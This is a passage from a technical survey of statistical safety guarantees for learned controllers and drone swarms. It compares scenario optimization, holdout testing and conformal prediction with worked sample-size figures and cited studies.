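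One of their shapes is a grid, and the estimated set is every cell that at least one sample reached. Each occupied cell counts as one support scenario. On a 20-by-20 grid, 1,000 runs of the Duffing oscillator occupied 67 cells, which gives an ε of 0.251 at β = 10^−9. With 5,000 runs, ε fell to 0.078. A grid can follow any shape, including separate pieces, but a grid over 120 dimensions has so many cells that nearly every mission would land in a new one, bringing the number of support scenarios close to M and ε close to 1.

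The other shape is a sum of radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps that each have a center and a width. The set contains the points where the sum exceeds a threshold. Finding the support scenarios for this shape requires removing each run in turn and refitting the widths, so 3,000 runs require 3,000 further optimizations.

The number of support scenarios also varies between samples. It ranged from 5 to 24 in 100 repetitions of 1,000 oscillator runs each, so the formula would give an ε anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.13 for the same system. In a separate comparison of sample sizes, 2,000 runs gave an ε of 0.033 and 3,000 runs gave 0.035, because the larger sample happened to contain about twice as many support scenarios. Engineers who use wait-and-judge will probably need to draw more missions than the typical result suggests.

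### The holdout test

Dietrich and colleagues (2025) recommend a simpler procedure, the holdout method. They fit the set to some of the runs, freeze it, and count how many of the remaining runs leave it. The exact binomial bound then applies as it does to any fixed set. The set can be nonconvex, the solver can stop early, and a neural network can define the boundary, since none of this affects the test.

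A comparison of the holdout method and wait-and-judge used sets made of radial basis functions, with 3,000 runs in total and β = 10^−9. The holdout method had to divide the runs between fitting and testing, while wait-and-judge used all of them for both.

| System | Method | Runs for fitting / testing | ε | Size of set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | holdout | 1,500 / 1,500 | 0.018 | 1.54 | 10–15 seconds |
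| Duffing oscillator | wait-and-judge | 3,000 / none | 0.035 | 1.55 | about 22 minutes |
| Quadrotor | holdout | 1,000 / 2,000 | 0.019 | 27.74 | 35–50 seconds |
| Quadrotor | wait-and-judge | 3,000 / none | 0.051 | 27.80 | about 5.5 hours |

The holdout method at least halved the bound for a set of the same size, because it fixes the set before drawing the test runs. The wait-and-judge bound has to hold whichever s of the M runs turn out to be the support scenarios, so it includes a factor C(M, s) to cover every possible choice, which the holdout bound does not have.

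The holdout rows show the best of nine splits for each system. Dividing β by nine to allow for this choice would raise the oscillator's ε only from 0.018 to about 0.019. Extreme splits gave much larger values of ε. For the oscillator, a set fitted to ten runs missed so many of the others that ε was 0.776. Fitting the set to 2,990 runs left only ten for the test, and ε was 0.874.

Dietrich and colleagues also fitted a tube to 1,500 trajectories of a simple linear system with two state variables. Of 1,500 fresh trajectories, 138 (about 9%) left the tube at some moment, so ε was 0.144. They did not try wait-and-judge, which would have meant refitting the whole tube for every trajectory. So many trajectories left the tube even in two dimensions, which is a reason for caution when fitting tubes to swarms.

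The 2,060 missions in the earlier table therefore cover only the test. The number needed to fit a set good enough to pass still grows with dimension. If engineers fit the joint ellipsoid for 20 drones to 20,000 missions, the theory guarantees only that it will miss at most 37% of new missions on average. Engineers could detect a miss rate that high with the test, but they would need a better set to lower it.

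One repair is to keep the ellipsoid's shape and enlarge it until it contains every mission in a fresh sample. This is a scenario program with a single parameter, the scale, so 2,062 missions are enough for ε = 0.01 and β = 10^−9, however many parameters the original shape had. The enlarged set may, however, overlap the collision set. Conformal prediction rescales sets in much the same way.

Scaling also makes it easy to discard samples. In their 2026 comparison, Dietrich and colleagues rescaled an ellipsoid around the oscillator's states at ε = 0.05 and β = 10^−9. With 1,047 runs they could discard only 6, and the set hardly shrank. With 72,347 runs they could discard 3,231, close to the 3,617 violations expected at a violation probability of 5%. Their simplified formula for k, the number of discards allowed, is quite conservative for small samples. The exact condition would have allowed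 15 discards with 1,047 runs.

### Sets of safe starting states

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses the same statistics to find safe starting states. It works with a backward reachable tube rather than a forward reachable set. The tube contains the starting states from which a collision will follow whatever the controller does, and states outside it are safe to start from. A neural network estimates the tube and also supplies the steering, and the statistical check accounts for the network's errors.

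Lin and Bansal's main example has three vehicles in a plane, each with a position and a heading, for nine state variables. The vehicles drive at constant speed, and a collision occurs when two of them come within 0.25 units of each other. They draw starting states from the region the network classifies as safe, simulate each one, and count the collisions. An earlier method accepted a region only if no sampled start led to a collision, so a few errors by the network could make the method discard a large region.

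Accepting some failures increased the safe region's volume by 45%, from 0.56 to 0.81, but lowered the assurance from 99.999% to 99.974%. The bound on the share of unsafe starts is therefore 26 times as high, at 0.026% instead of 0.001%. A planner that can choose among many starting positions may prefer the smaller region, whereas vehicles that have to start wherever they are gain much more from the larger one.

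Lin and Bansal set β, the allowed chance of a wrong bound, to 10^−16 and simulated millions of starting states. This β is small enough that engineers can compare a thousand candidate regions on the same data and keep the total chance of a wrong bound below 10^−12.

They also retrained the network on simulated outcomes so that its ranking of starting states matched what its own steering could achieve. At 99.99% assurance, this increased the vehicles' safe volume only from 0.782 to 0.80. The effect was much larger for a rocket that had to land while avoiding forbidden zones: no region qualified before retraining, and the safe volume was 0.19 afterward.

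*From Global to Local* (2026) runs this kind of check during flight, for a drone that tries to overtake an opponent and pass through a gate first. Its guarantee also concerns starting states and has two stages. In the coarse stage, the drone's software simulates pairs of nearby starts under the same controls and finds the smallest bound on how far the two runs drift apart. It then subtracts an allowance for this drift from the predicted safety margin and certifies the starts where some margin remains.

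The paper requires 158 pairs for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, which is what the simple formula gives for one parameter. But each time step has its own drift bound, and a run is safe only if all the bounds hold. Fitting the bounds for all 30 steps in one program involves 30 parameters, for which the same formula requires about 740 pairs. The 158 pairs therefore support the stated 10% for any single step but not for the whole run.

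In the local stage, the software tries to certify a ball of states just beyond the coarse region. It simulates 158 random starts in the ball, and if any fails, it shrinks the ball and tries again with new starts. The paper's guarantee covers only the final batch, and accounting for the repeated attempts is left to future work. This gap is easy to close because, if more than 10% of the starts in a ball would fail, the chance that 158 in a row succeed is about 6 in 100 million. Even over a hundred attempts, the total chance of certifying such a ball stays far below the stated β of 0.001.

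The authors chose a violation probability of 10%, which is high for a collision, to keep the number of simulations small enough to run during the race. They point out that ε refers to starts drawn from their sampling distributions, not to the states the drone meets while racing. In 500 simulated races, the drone won safely more often than drones using the alternative controllers. This is evidence for the method as a whole, but it does not follow from the certificate.

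### Scenario bounds and learned policies

*Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) treats the policy itself as the fitted object, with the network's weights in place of the ellipsoid's parameters. It uses the discarding condition, with h set to the number of policy parameters, for teams that learn to fight battles in the game StarCraft II and to drive in a traffic simulator.

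Their definition of safety is also weaker than a rule against collisions. A run counts as safe if the number of lost agents stays at or below a threshold, and they suggest a threshold of one less than the team size. With that threshold, a run that loses nine of ten vehicles would count as safe.

Hazra and colleagues argue that ε will be very small if there are fewer parameters than sampled runs. The condition they cite does not support this, because it can hold only if ε exceeds roughly h/M, the ratio of parameters to runs. With twice as many runs as parameters, ε would be above 0.5. A modestly sized policy with 100,000 weights would need more than ten million runs to bring ε down to 0.01. The theorem also assumes a convex program, and training a neural network is not one. The paper reports no numerical value of ε for its trained teams, and the evidence that they did better in the games comes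 from ordinary test runs.

It is sounder to combine the two by training on scenarios and using fresh missions for the guarantee. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) trains a policy until it meets every constraint on a stored set of scenarios, then checks it on new random draws. If the check finds failures, they are added to the stored set and training resumes with a smaller learning rate. The next check starts from scratch, so the guarantee covers only the policy that passes.

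## Conformal prediction: widening a predicted tube until it covers

In conformal prediction, engineers first choose the share ε of missions they can tolerate leaving the tube. The method then computes how far to widen the tube, or how far to shrink it if it is larger than necessary. A holdout test instead bounds the share of missions that leave a fixed tube. If that bound is 14%, engineers know that the tube is too small, but not how much larger to make it. Liu and colleagues describe conformal prediction as a calibration layer on top of an existing estimate of the reachable set.

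### Predict, score, rank and widen

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which fits a predictor to one group of missions and calibrates it on another. For the 20 crossing drones, it has four steps.

1. Predict. Train a predictor on some missions. Given the drones' starting states, it returns a predicted joint state for each of the 100 decision steps.
2. Score. Simulate M further missions, the calibration set, and give each a nonconformity score, a single number for how far the mission departed from its prediction. One possible score is the largest position error of any drone at any step.
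3. Rank. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position k = ⌈(M+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. Widen. The tube for a new mission contains every trajectory whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

With 19 calibration missions and ε = 0.05, k is 19, so the threshold is the largest score. If that score is 1.4 m, the tube contains every flight in which all drones stay within 1.4 m of their predicted positions.

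Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision in practice. The guarantee holds for any score and any predictor, but a bad predictor produces high scores and therefore a very wide tube.

### Why the ranked score is high enough

The proof needs one assumption: the M calibration missions and the new mission are exchangeable, and the predictor was trained on none of them. Their M + 1 scores are then exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to M + 1. The new mission stays in the tube exactly when its score is among the k lowest of the M + 1. Therefore

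P(new mission stays in the tube) = k/(M+1) ≥ 1 − ε

Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, it exceeds 1 − ε by at most 1/(M+1), so the method hardly overshoots its target.

The argument holds for any number of drones, any physics and any predictor accuracy, but its exchangeability assumption is easy to break. If a team trains two predictors and keeps the one with the smaller errors on the calibration missions, the calibration scores will tend to be lower than a new mission's score, and the guarantee no longer holds. It also fails if a team flies all its calibration missions in the same 30 wind fields, because a mission in a new wind field is not exchangeable with them.

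### The smallest calibration set

There are only M scores to choose from, so k cannot exceed M. The condition (M+1)(1−ε) ≤ M simplifies to

M ≥ 1/ε − 1

With too few calibration missions, k equals M + 1. There are only M calibration scores, so the rule sets the threshold to infinity and the tube becomes the entire state space. An ε of 0.05 needs at least 19 calibration missions, 0.001 needs at least 999, and one in a million needs at least 999,999. A better predictor makes the tube narrower but cannot lower these numbers, because the new mission has a 1/(M+1) chance of scoring highest with any predictor.

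### Coverage on average and coverage of one tube

The probability in the rank argument, called marginal coverage, is taken over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new mission. It therefore averages over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn, but a team usually draws one set, computes one threshold and uses it for every later flight. The coverage for that particular set is called training-conditional coverage, and it can be lower than 1 − ε.

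Its distribution has a simple form if the missions are independent and ties never occur. Replace each score by the share of all possible missions that score lower. These shares are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage obtained from a given calibration set is the kth smallest of M such numbers, so

training-conditional coverage ~ Beta(k, M+1−k)

The mean is k/(M+1), as in the rank argument. The spread matters most when ε is small. With 999 missions, the minimum for ε = 0.001, there is a 37% chance (0.999^999) that the true violation probability exceeds 0.001.

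*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher threshold to turn the average guarantee into a PAC guarantee. The threshold is the highest score remaining after the j highest are ignored, where j is the largest number of failures for which the exact binomial bound is still at most ε. If the bound exceeds ε even for j = 0, the calibration set is too small.

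| ε | Fewest missions, marginal coverage | Fewest missions, β = 0.05 | Fewest missions, β = 10^−9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 | 405 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 | 2,062 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 | 20,713 |

Huang and colleagues checked both thresholds on a linear system with five state variables, using 100 calibration runs and ε = 0.05. The marginal rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score, and the Beta distribution gives a 43.6% chance that coverage falls below 95%. When they repeated the calibration 1,000 times, coverage fell below 95% in 44.2% of the repetitions. The PAC rule sets the threshold at the second-highest score, and coverage fell short in 3.7% of cases, as predicted. The PAC threshold made the volume of the final set 27% larger than the marginal threshold did. With 1,000 calibration runs, the increase was 6%.

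Marginal coverage is enough for a team that recalibrates often, for example before each day's flights, because its good and bad calibration sets average out. A team that calibrates once and then flies 10,000 missions needs the PAC version, which requires the missions to be independent. Marginal coverage requires only that they be exchangeable.

Calibration can greatly reduce the number of samples needed for a flexible shape. Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi (2023), in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction*, fit the same kind of polynomial that Devonport and colleagues used for the Duffing oscillator, then set its cutoff with separate samples. If the cutoff is the polynomial's highest value on those calibration samples, the zero-failure rule applies. Reaching ε = 0.05 and β = 10^−9 then takes 405 calibration samples, plus those used to fit the polynomial,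 compared with 156,626 samples under the bound from statistical learning theory.

Splitting the missions means each one is used for either fitting or calibration. Full conformal prediction uses every mission for both, but it must refit the predictor for every candidate outcome. It also has no general PAC guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, with probability close to ε, the resulting sets miss every new outcome.

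### A surrogate network and a sound enclosure

A prediction starts from one known state, but a reachable tube has to cover every permitted starting state. To cover them all, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, first train a surrogate neural network that takes a starting state and returns the whole predicted trajectory at once. They then use a sound tool to enclose everything the surrogate could output for any permitted starting state, and widen this enclosure by the conformal error.

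If a new mission's score is below the threshold, its trajectory lies within a box of known size around its prediction. That prediction lies inside the sound enclosure, so the trajectory lies inside the enclosure widened by the box. Computing the enclosure adds no probability of failure, so the widened tube contains a new mission's trajectory with at least the probability that its score is below the threshold.

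This avoids much of the difficulty of enclosing a closed loop, because the tool encloses the outputs of one network once, instead of alternating between policy and physics for 100 steps while the excess builds up. The surrogate has to suit this use, so Hashemi and colleagues penalize networks whose output changes steeply with the starting state, since their enclosures tend to be loose. They also train the network to minimize a high quantile of the score instead of the mean squared error. The widening depends on the worst few percent of errors, and a network can have a low average error and still be far off in those cases. On a system with two state variables, this training gave a visibly tighter tube.

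Their largest example is a quadcopter with 12 state variables and a neural network controller, hovering for five seconds divided into 100 time steps. Training the surrogate took 40,000 runs and about two hours, and computing the tube took under three minutes. They used 20,000 calibration runs and a target coverage of 99.99%. All 10,000 test runs stayed inside the tube, and about 99.99% of 300,000 further runs scored below the threshold.

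The guarantee for this example is marginal rather than PAC, and the difference is considerable at such a small ε. Hashemi and colleagues note that 10,000 calibration runs keep the variance of the coverage below 0.000025 and call the guarantee tight for any ε. But that bound allows a standard deviation of up to 0.005, 50 times the permitted violation probability ε = 0.0001. The actual standard deviation for the quadcopter is much smaller, about 0.00007, but still close to ε. A calibration set of 20,000 runs has a 41% chance of giving a threshold that more than one run in 10,000 exceeds. The 300,000 further runs suggest that this threshold was a good one, but a PAC guarantee with β = 0.05 would have required about 30,000 calibration runs.

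For the 20 crossing drones, the surrogate would have 120 inputs and 12,000 outputs. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) uses principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few combinations of them and could reduce the number of outputs. The inputs are a harder problem. Hashemi and colleagues split the quadcopter's starting region into 64 pieces to keep the enclosure tight, as many as halving each of its six uncertain variables would give. Halving all 120 of the swarm's variables would give about 10^36 pieces. If the drones' starting states are known at takeoff, engineers can skip the enclosure and use the error box around a single prediction.

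### One score per mission or 12,000 separate bounds

An earlier version of the surrogate method computed a separate conformal bound for each state variable at each time step. All of these bounds must hold at once to cover a whole mission. Dividing ε among them keeps the chance that any of them fails to at most ε, because by the union bound that chance is no more than the sum of the individual chances.

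For the crossing drones, 120 variables at 100 steps need 12,000 bounds. At ε = 0.05, each may fail with probability at most 0.05/12,000, about four in a million. The rule for the smallest calibration set then requires 239,999 missions. If the score is instead the largest error over all variables and steps, one threshold replaces all 12,000, and 19 missions are enough for marginal coverage or 59 for a PAC guarantee with β = 0.05. Neither figure grows with the number of drones or the length of the mission.

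The union bound is so conservative because it adds up the failure probabilities as if no two errors occurred in the same mission. In a swarm, a single gust can push several drones off course for many steps, and under the maximum score these errors count as one bad mission.

Hashemi and colleagues report the same effect for the quadcopter, where 1,200 separate bounds at 99.99% coverage would require 24 million calibration runs instead of 10,000. The rank argument gives 12 million, about half as many as their formula, but that is still more than a thousand times 10,000.

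A maximum score compares errors in meters with errors in meters per second, and errors after one second with errors after 60, so the errors need to be scaled first. Without scaling, the largest kind of error determines the width for all the others. Huang and colleagues divide each error by its standard deviation in the training runs. In a test where one of five variables had 20 times the noise of the others, leaving out this step increased the volume of the final set 554-fold. Hashemi and colleagues learn the scaling factors together with the surrogate, which lets them narrow the tube where predictions are good. The factors must always come from missions outside the calibration set.

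### Using what engineers already know

The surrogate method treats the whole simulator as a black box. When engineers know part of the system exactly, they can apply statistics only to the rest. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) do this for vehicles with known dynamics and a known controller, where a neural network estimates the vehicle's state from camera images. They calibrate a bound on the network's estimation error and pass it to a sound reachability tool as a limit on the disturbance. If the error stays within its bound throughout a mission, the vehicle stays inside the computed sets.

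The bound on estimation error varies with the vehicle's state, because a camera image may blur at high speed. The method divides the state space into regions and scores each mission in each region by its largest estimation error there. The union bound then applies to the regions instead of the time steps. With ten regions and ε = 0.05, each region's bound needs at least 199 calibration scores.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extend the method to regions in several dimensions and allow unequal shares of ε among them. A larger share tightens the bound in a region with large errors, and a smaller share loosens the bound only slightly where errors are small. A genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates candidate solutions, chooses the boundaries and the shares. In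 tests on a simulated car that climbs a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with laser sensors, the reachable sets were much smaller than with error bounds that vary only over time.

Drones that estimate their neighbors' positions from camera images have errors of this kind, so the statistical half of the method could carry over to a swarm. But the sound tool used in the other half would still have to enclose the closed loop of all 20 drones, which is the usual obstacle.

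Huang and colleagues, who start with less knowledge, fit a linear model to recorded runs, propagate all permitted starts and inputs through it, and widen the result by the calibrated prediction error. This error comes only from noise and flaws in the model, so if the model is good, the error is nearly the same under any controller. In one test, the calibration runs had random inputs, while the new runs started at a corner of the permitted region and held the input constant at one of its limits. Their tube covered practically all of the new runs. Two kinds of tube calibrated directly on the states covered 67% and 11% of them, although both had met the 95% target on runs like those used for calibration.

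The wider coverage made the final set about six times the volume of the directly calibrated ones. The tube can stay valid after a change of policy because it allows every input within the limits at every step, not just the ones the policy would choose. This creates a further problem for a swarm, because a tube of this kind for the crossing drones would include flights in which two drones steer straight at each other.

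In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict one time step, calibrate an interval for its error, and apply reachability analysis to the policy and the learned model together for as many steps as they need. Hashemi and colleagues, by contrast, would have to train a new surrogate for a longer mission. During training, Ma and colleagues also reward policies that they can verify over longer horizons, and they test this on seven control tasks, including drone control. But adding a new error allowance at every step can make the sets large. When Huang and colleagues calibrated one-step errors in their linear system, the set after five steps had 11 times the volume of the one they got by calibrating the accumulated error.

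### How the three methods compare

Ignoring the highest scores and taking the largest that remains is also a scenario program, with the threshold as its single parameter and the ignored missions as the discarded scenarios. Dietrich and colleagues (2026) show that conformal prediction and scenario optimization give identical sets if they start from the same shape and keep the same number of missions. The guarantees also match. With h = 1, the condition for discarding scenarios becomes the exact binomial bound that Huang and colleagues use to choose j.

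Conformal prediction and scenario optimization seem to differ more on the rescaled ellipsoids around the Duffing oscillator's states. With 72,347 runs, they produced nearly the same set, but with 1,047 runs, conformal prediction reduced the ellipsoid's area by 3.2 and scenario optimization reduced it by only 0.2.

The two smaller sets have different guarantees, though. The conformal run used the marginal rule, which leaves out the 51 highest scores. Dietrich and colleagues chose the number of runs so that coverage would be within 0.05 of the target, so the violation probability could be as high as 10%. For the scenario set, which leaves out six runs, that probability is guaranteed to be at most 5%. Under the exact condition, both methods would leave out 15 runs and produce the same set. The paper's conclusion that conformal prediction needs more data for a PAC guarantee therefore applies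 to the marginal rule, not to the method in general.

The holdout test has an advantage when engineers want to use the number of violations they observe. Lin and Bansal had argued that conformal prediction and scenario optimization are equivalent by counting the violations in a sample and setting the conformal error rate to match. Dietrich and colleagues point out that this is incorrect, because the error rate must be fixed before anyone sees the calibration scores, and the violation count depends on those scores.

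They repair the argument by making the conformal bound hold for every possible count at once. With M runs, there are M + 1 possible counts, from 0 to M, so the bound for each count is allowed to fail with probability at most β/(M+1). The holdout test doesn't need to divide β, because its set was fixed in advance and only the count is random. The table gives averages over 50 trials with the oscillator at β = 10^−9.

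| Fresh runs | ε, holdout test | ε, conformal prediction | Area, holdout test | Area, conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 | 19.5 | 19.1–19.7 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 | 19.5 | 19.4–19.6 |

The conformal bound is 24% higher with 1,500 runs and 15% higher with 15,000, for sets of almost the same size. This difference comes entirely from choosing the error rate after the count. A team that decides in advance to ignore the ten highest scores gets the same ε as a holdout test with ten violations. The correction does not invalidate binomial bounds on sets of safe starting states, which hold without conformal prediction if engineers fix the set before sampling.

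### When to widen the tube

Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout test for a tight bound with few assumptions, and scenario optimization for finding a set and its guarantee together. They see a use for conformal prediction when the predicted set is poor. One example is their own tube for a linear system, which 9% of fresh trajectories left. If the specification allows only 5%, a holdout test can only reject the tube, while conformal calibration finds the width that meets the requirement. A one-parameter scenario program would give the same width, so the two methods differ mostly in vocabulary here. Of the three, only conformal prediction still gives a guarantee, though a marginal one, when the missions are exchangeable but not independent.

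Widening cannot fix every prediction. If gusts decide which drone goes first, a network trained to keep its errors small will probably predict something between the two passing orders that a single ellipsoid cannot separate. Every mission then gets a high score, and the widened tube includes the collision.

A tube can also become too wide to prove that drones stay far enough apart. If the policy should keep two drones 2 m apart and the threshold is 0.8 m, each drone could be 0.8 m closer to the other than predicted. That would leave 0.4 m between them, less than the 0.5 m limit, so the check is inconclusive. This happens even if the same gust always pushes both drones the same way and they never come closer than 1.9 m. A score based on the distance between the drones would avoid this problem.

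## Coverage for many interacting agents

A conformal threshold or a binomial bound applies to the quantity engineers measure in each mission. In a swarm, they can measure each drone's error, the largest error of any drone, or the distances between drones, and the resulting guarantees differ widely. Using the calibrated threshold as a safety margin creates another problem, because the drones then fly differently than they did in the missions used to calibrate it.

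### Why 20 drones are one sample

The 20 drones in a mission fly through the same wind and react to one another, so their errors are dependent. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) therefore count each mission, rather than each robot, as one sample.

Counting drones rather than missions as samples is the same mistake as flying many missions in the same few wind fields. Suppose a team flies 15 missions and treats the 300 drone flights as independent samples, enough for a PAC threshold with ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05. If a storm hits 2% of missions and throws every drone far off course, there is a 74% chance that none of the 15 missions encounters a storm. The team would then choose a threshold that 2% of drone flights exceed, more than the 1% allowed, so the chance of a wrong bound is 74% instead of 5%.

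Statisticians call such data hierarchical. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, point out that grouped observations may not be exchangeable. For example, swapping two drones between a calm mission and a stormy one produces data that are very unlikely to occur. They use a weaker condition, under which groups are exchangeable with each other and members are exchangeable within each group. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) distinguishes predictions for a new group from further predictions for a group already in the data. A drone in a future mission belongs to a new group, so data from more drones in past missions are a poor substitute for data from more missions. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the intermediate case, where some members of the new group have already finished.

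All of these methods give a guarantee for one drone. If that is enough, engineers can pick one drone at random from each independent mission and ignore the other 19, so that the scores are independent. A guarantee for the whole swarm requires one score per mission. *Conformal Koopman Certificates for Nonlinear Multi-Agent Consensus on Time-Evolving Graphs* (2026) takes this approach for agents that must reach agreement over a changing network. With 200 calibration trajectories and ε = 0.1, the threshold is the 181st smallest score, however many agents each trajectory contains.

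### Each drone, all drones and every pair

Engineers can make three kinds of claim about the crossing drones:

- **Per-agent coverage:** any given drone stays in its own tube with probability at least 1 − ε.
- **Joint coverage:** all 20 drones stay in their tubes during the same mission with probability at least 1 − ε.
- **Pairwise coverage:** with probability at least 1 − ε, no two drones come closer than a stated distance at any time.

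Joint coverage implies per-agent coverage with the same ε, but the reverse is not true. If each drone has a 1% chance of leaving its tube, the union bound limits the chance that at least one does so to 20 × 1% = 20%. Twenty separate 99% claims therefore guarantee only 80% jointly. *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2021) notes that intervals built this way hold whatever the dependence but are conservative. How conservative they are depends on whether the failures tend to coincide:

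| How each drone's 1% of failures occur | Missions in which all 20 drones stay inside |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same mission | 80% |
| Independently | 81.8% |
| 90% in shared storms, the rest independently | 97.1% |
| Always all 20 together | 99% |

Assuming that drones fail independently gives a figure barely better than the worst case. The true figure is much better when a shared cause such as a storm produces most of the failures. It equals the worst case if one drone's detour lets the others hold their course and a different drone detours each time. In every row, an average of 0.2 drones per mission leave their tubes, so when failures coincide, fewer missions have failures but those that do involve more drones.

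Engineers usually don't know which row describes their swarm, but they don't need to if they score each mission by the largest error of any drone, because one threshold then covers all the drones at once. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) instead divided the permitted error probability among time steps and computed regions separately for each agent. *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (2023) used a single score to obtain regions for all agents and times.

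For missions that can tolerate a few bad drones, Cherenson and Panagou let engineers fix in advance how many drones may exceed their error bounds. With 20 drones and one permitted violator, the mission's score is the 19th smallest of the drones' errors, so a single stray drone does not affect it. The violator can differ from mission to mission. If the score stays below the threshold in 95% of missions, a drone picked at random is within its bound at least 0.95 × 19/20, or about 90%, of the time. This guarantee suits search or tracking tasks in which another drone can take over, but not collision avoidance, because one stray drone can cause a collision.

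### Distances instead of overlapping tubes

Even with joint coverage, two drones' tubes can overlap when the drones never collide, because separate tubes do not record which positions occur together. Overlap therefore does not establish whether the drones collide. The separate boxes of a sound enclosure have the same limitation.

A score based on distances keeps this information. For every pair of agents and every moment, engineers subtract the actual distance from the predicted one, and the mission's score is the largest difference. If the calibrated threshold is s, then with probability at least 1 − ε, no pair is ever more than s closer than predicted throughout the mission.

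This is never worse than using position tubes. Two position errors of at most q can shorten a distance by at most 2q, so each mission's shortfall is at most twice its largest position error. Thresholds computed from the same calibration missions therefore satisfy s ≤ 2q.

The gain can be large. Suppose two drones' errors along the line between them have the same standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. Their relative error has standard deviation

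σ·√(2(1 − ρ))

The difference between two drones' position errors has a standard deviation of 1.41σ if the errors are independent and 0.45σ if their correlation ρ is 0.9. The position tubes allow for two full errors in opposite directions, which would be typical only if ρ were −1. The distance score also ignores errors that push drones apart. For the two drones that should fly 2 m apart, the position tubes guarantee a separation of 0.4 m. If shared gusts never shorten the distance by more than 0.1 m, the distance score guarantees 1.9 m.

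Here too, engineers need one score for the whole mission. If each of the 190 pairs had a separate 99% claim, the union bound on the probability of at least one failure would be 190%, which is no guarantee.

The distance score also depends on a sensible prediction. If a network predicts something between two possible passing orders, the predicted distance may be close to zero, which would make the guarantee useless. Engineers can then use the smallest distance in each mission instead, as in scenario optimization. They still need position tubes for rules about obstacles or no-fly zones. They can use the same missions for both guarantees if they divide ε between the two guarantees.

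### From 20 drones to 50

A guarantee for 20 drones does not cover 50, because the number of drones is part of the distribution being sampled. Fifty drones form 1,225 pairs instead of 190. If each pair kept the same small chance of colliding, the swarm's collision probability could rise about 6.4-fold, from 0.001 to 0.0064. This estimate is only a guess and is probably too low, because 50 drones in the same airspace meet more often and each swerve disturbs more neighbors. The formation-flying networks of Roy and colleagues also succeeded less often as flocks grew.

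The guarantee does not carry over to smaller swarms either. Any 20 drones in a swarm of 50 also react to the other 30, so they don't fly like a swarm of 20.

Testing the larger swarm takes 2,995 failure-free missions for ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the same as for 20 drones. A team might instead draw the swarm's size at random for each mission, say uniformly from 10 to 50. The guarantee would then apply only to the average failure rate across the 41 sizes. If all the failures happened at size 50, the failure rate there could be as high as 4.1% with an overall ε of 0.001. Bounding the failure rate for every size at once takes about 6,700 failure-free missions per size, so testing only the sizes that will fly requires fewer missions.

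In *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by considering only a fixed number of the agents closest to the vehicle. Their calibration then works in traffic of any density, but the guarantee does not cover the other vehicles. Cherenson and Panagou also fix the number of robots of each class in a mission before they calibrate.

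### How a calibrated margin changes the flights

Suppose the engineers find a threshold of 0.8 m and program every drone to keep that much extra distance from its neighbors' predicted paths. The drones then turn earlier and take wider detours. Their neighbors react, which changes the prediction errors. The calibration missions were flown under the old policy, so they are no longer exchangeable with new missions. Recalibrating produces a new threshold, which changes the flights again.

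A wider margin does not always make a system safer. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) construct a system with one state variable x, which starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. In the engineers' model, an input u changes x at rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)·u, which has the opposite sign. The original controller always applies u = −0.3, which increases x, so every run is safe.

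The engineers then measure the model's error over two-second runs and find that it stays below 1.34 in 90% of them. They add a safety filter that relies on the model and uses 1.34 as its margin. The filter wrongly classifies the original input as dangerous and replaces it with a positive one. In every run, x now falls below 0 and the model's error exceeds 1.34. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but it proves that no general guarantee can hold after the controller changes without some further assumption.

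Early methods mostly avoided this feedback. Muthali and colleagues protect one self-driving vehicle among human drivers. A neural network predicts the other drivers' steering and acceleration, and the method calibrates a range around each prediction. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability then solves a differential equation to turn these ranges into tubes of states the other vehicles can reach.

To cover N neighbors jointly with total error γ, the method allows each neighbor an error of 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/N). For γ = 0.05 and three neighbors, this is 1.70% each, compared with 1.67% under the union bound. The formula assumes that the neighbors act independently of each other once their past is known, which is doubtful over three seconds of traffic. If that assumption fails, the total error in this example is at most 5.09% instead of 5%.

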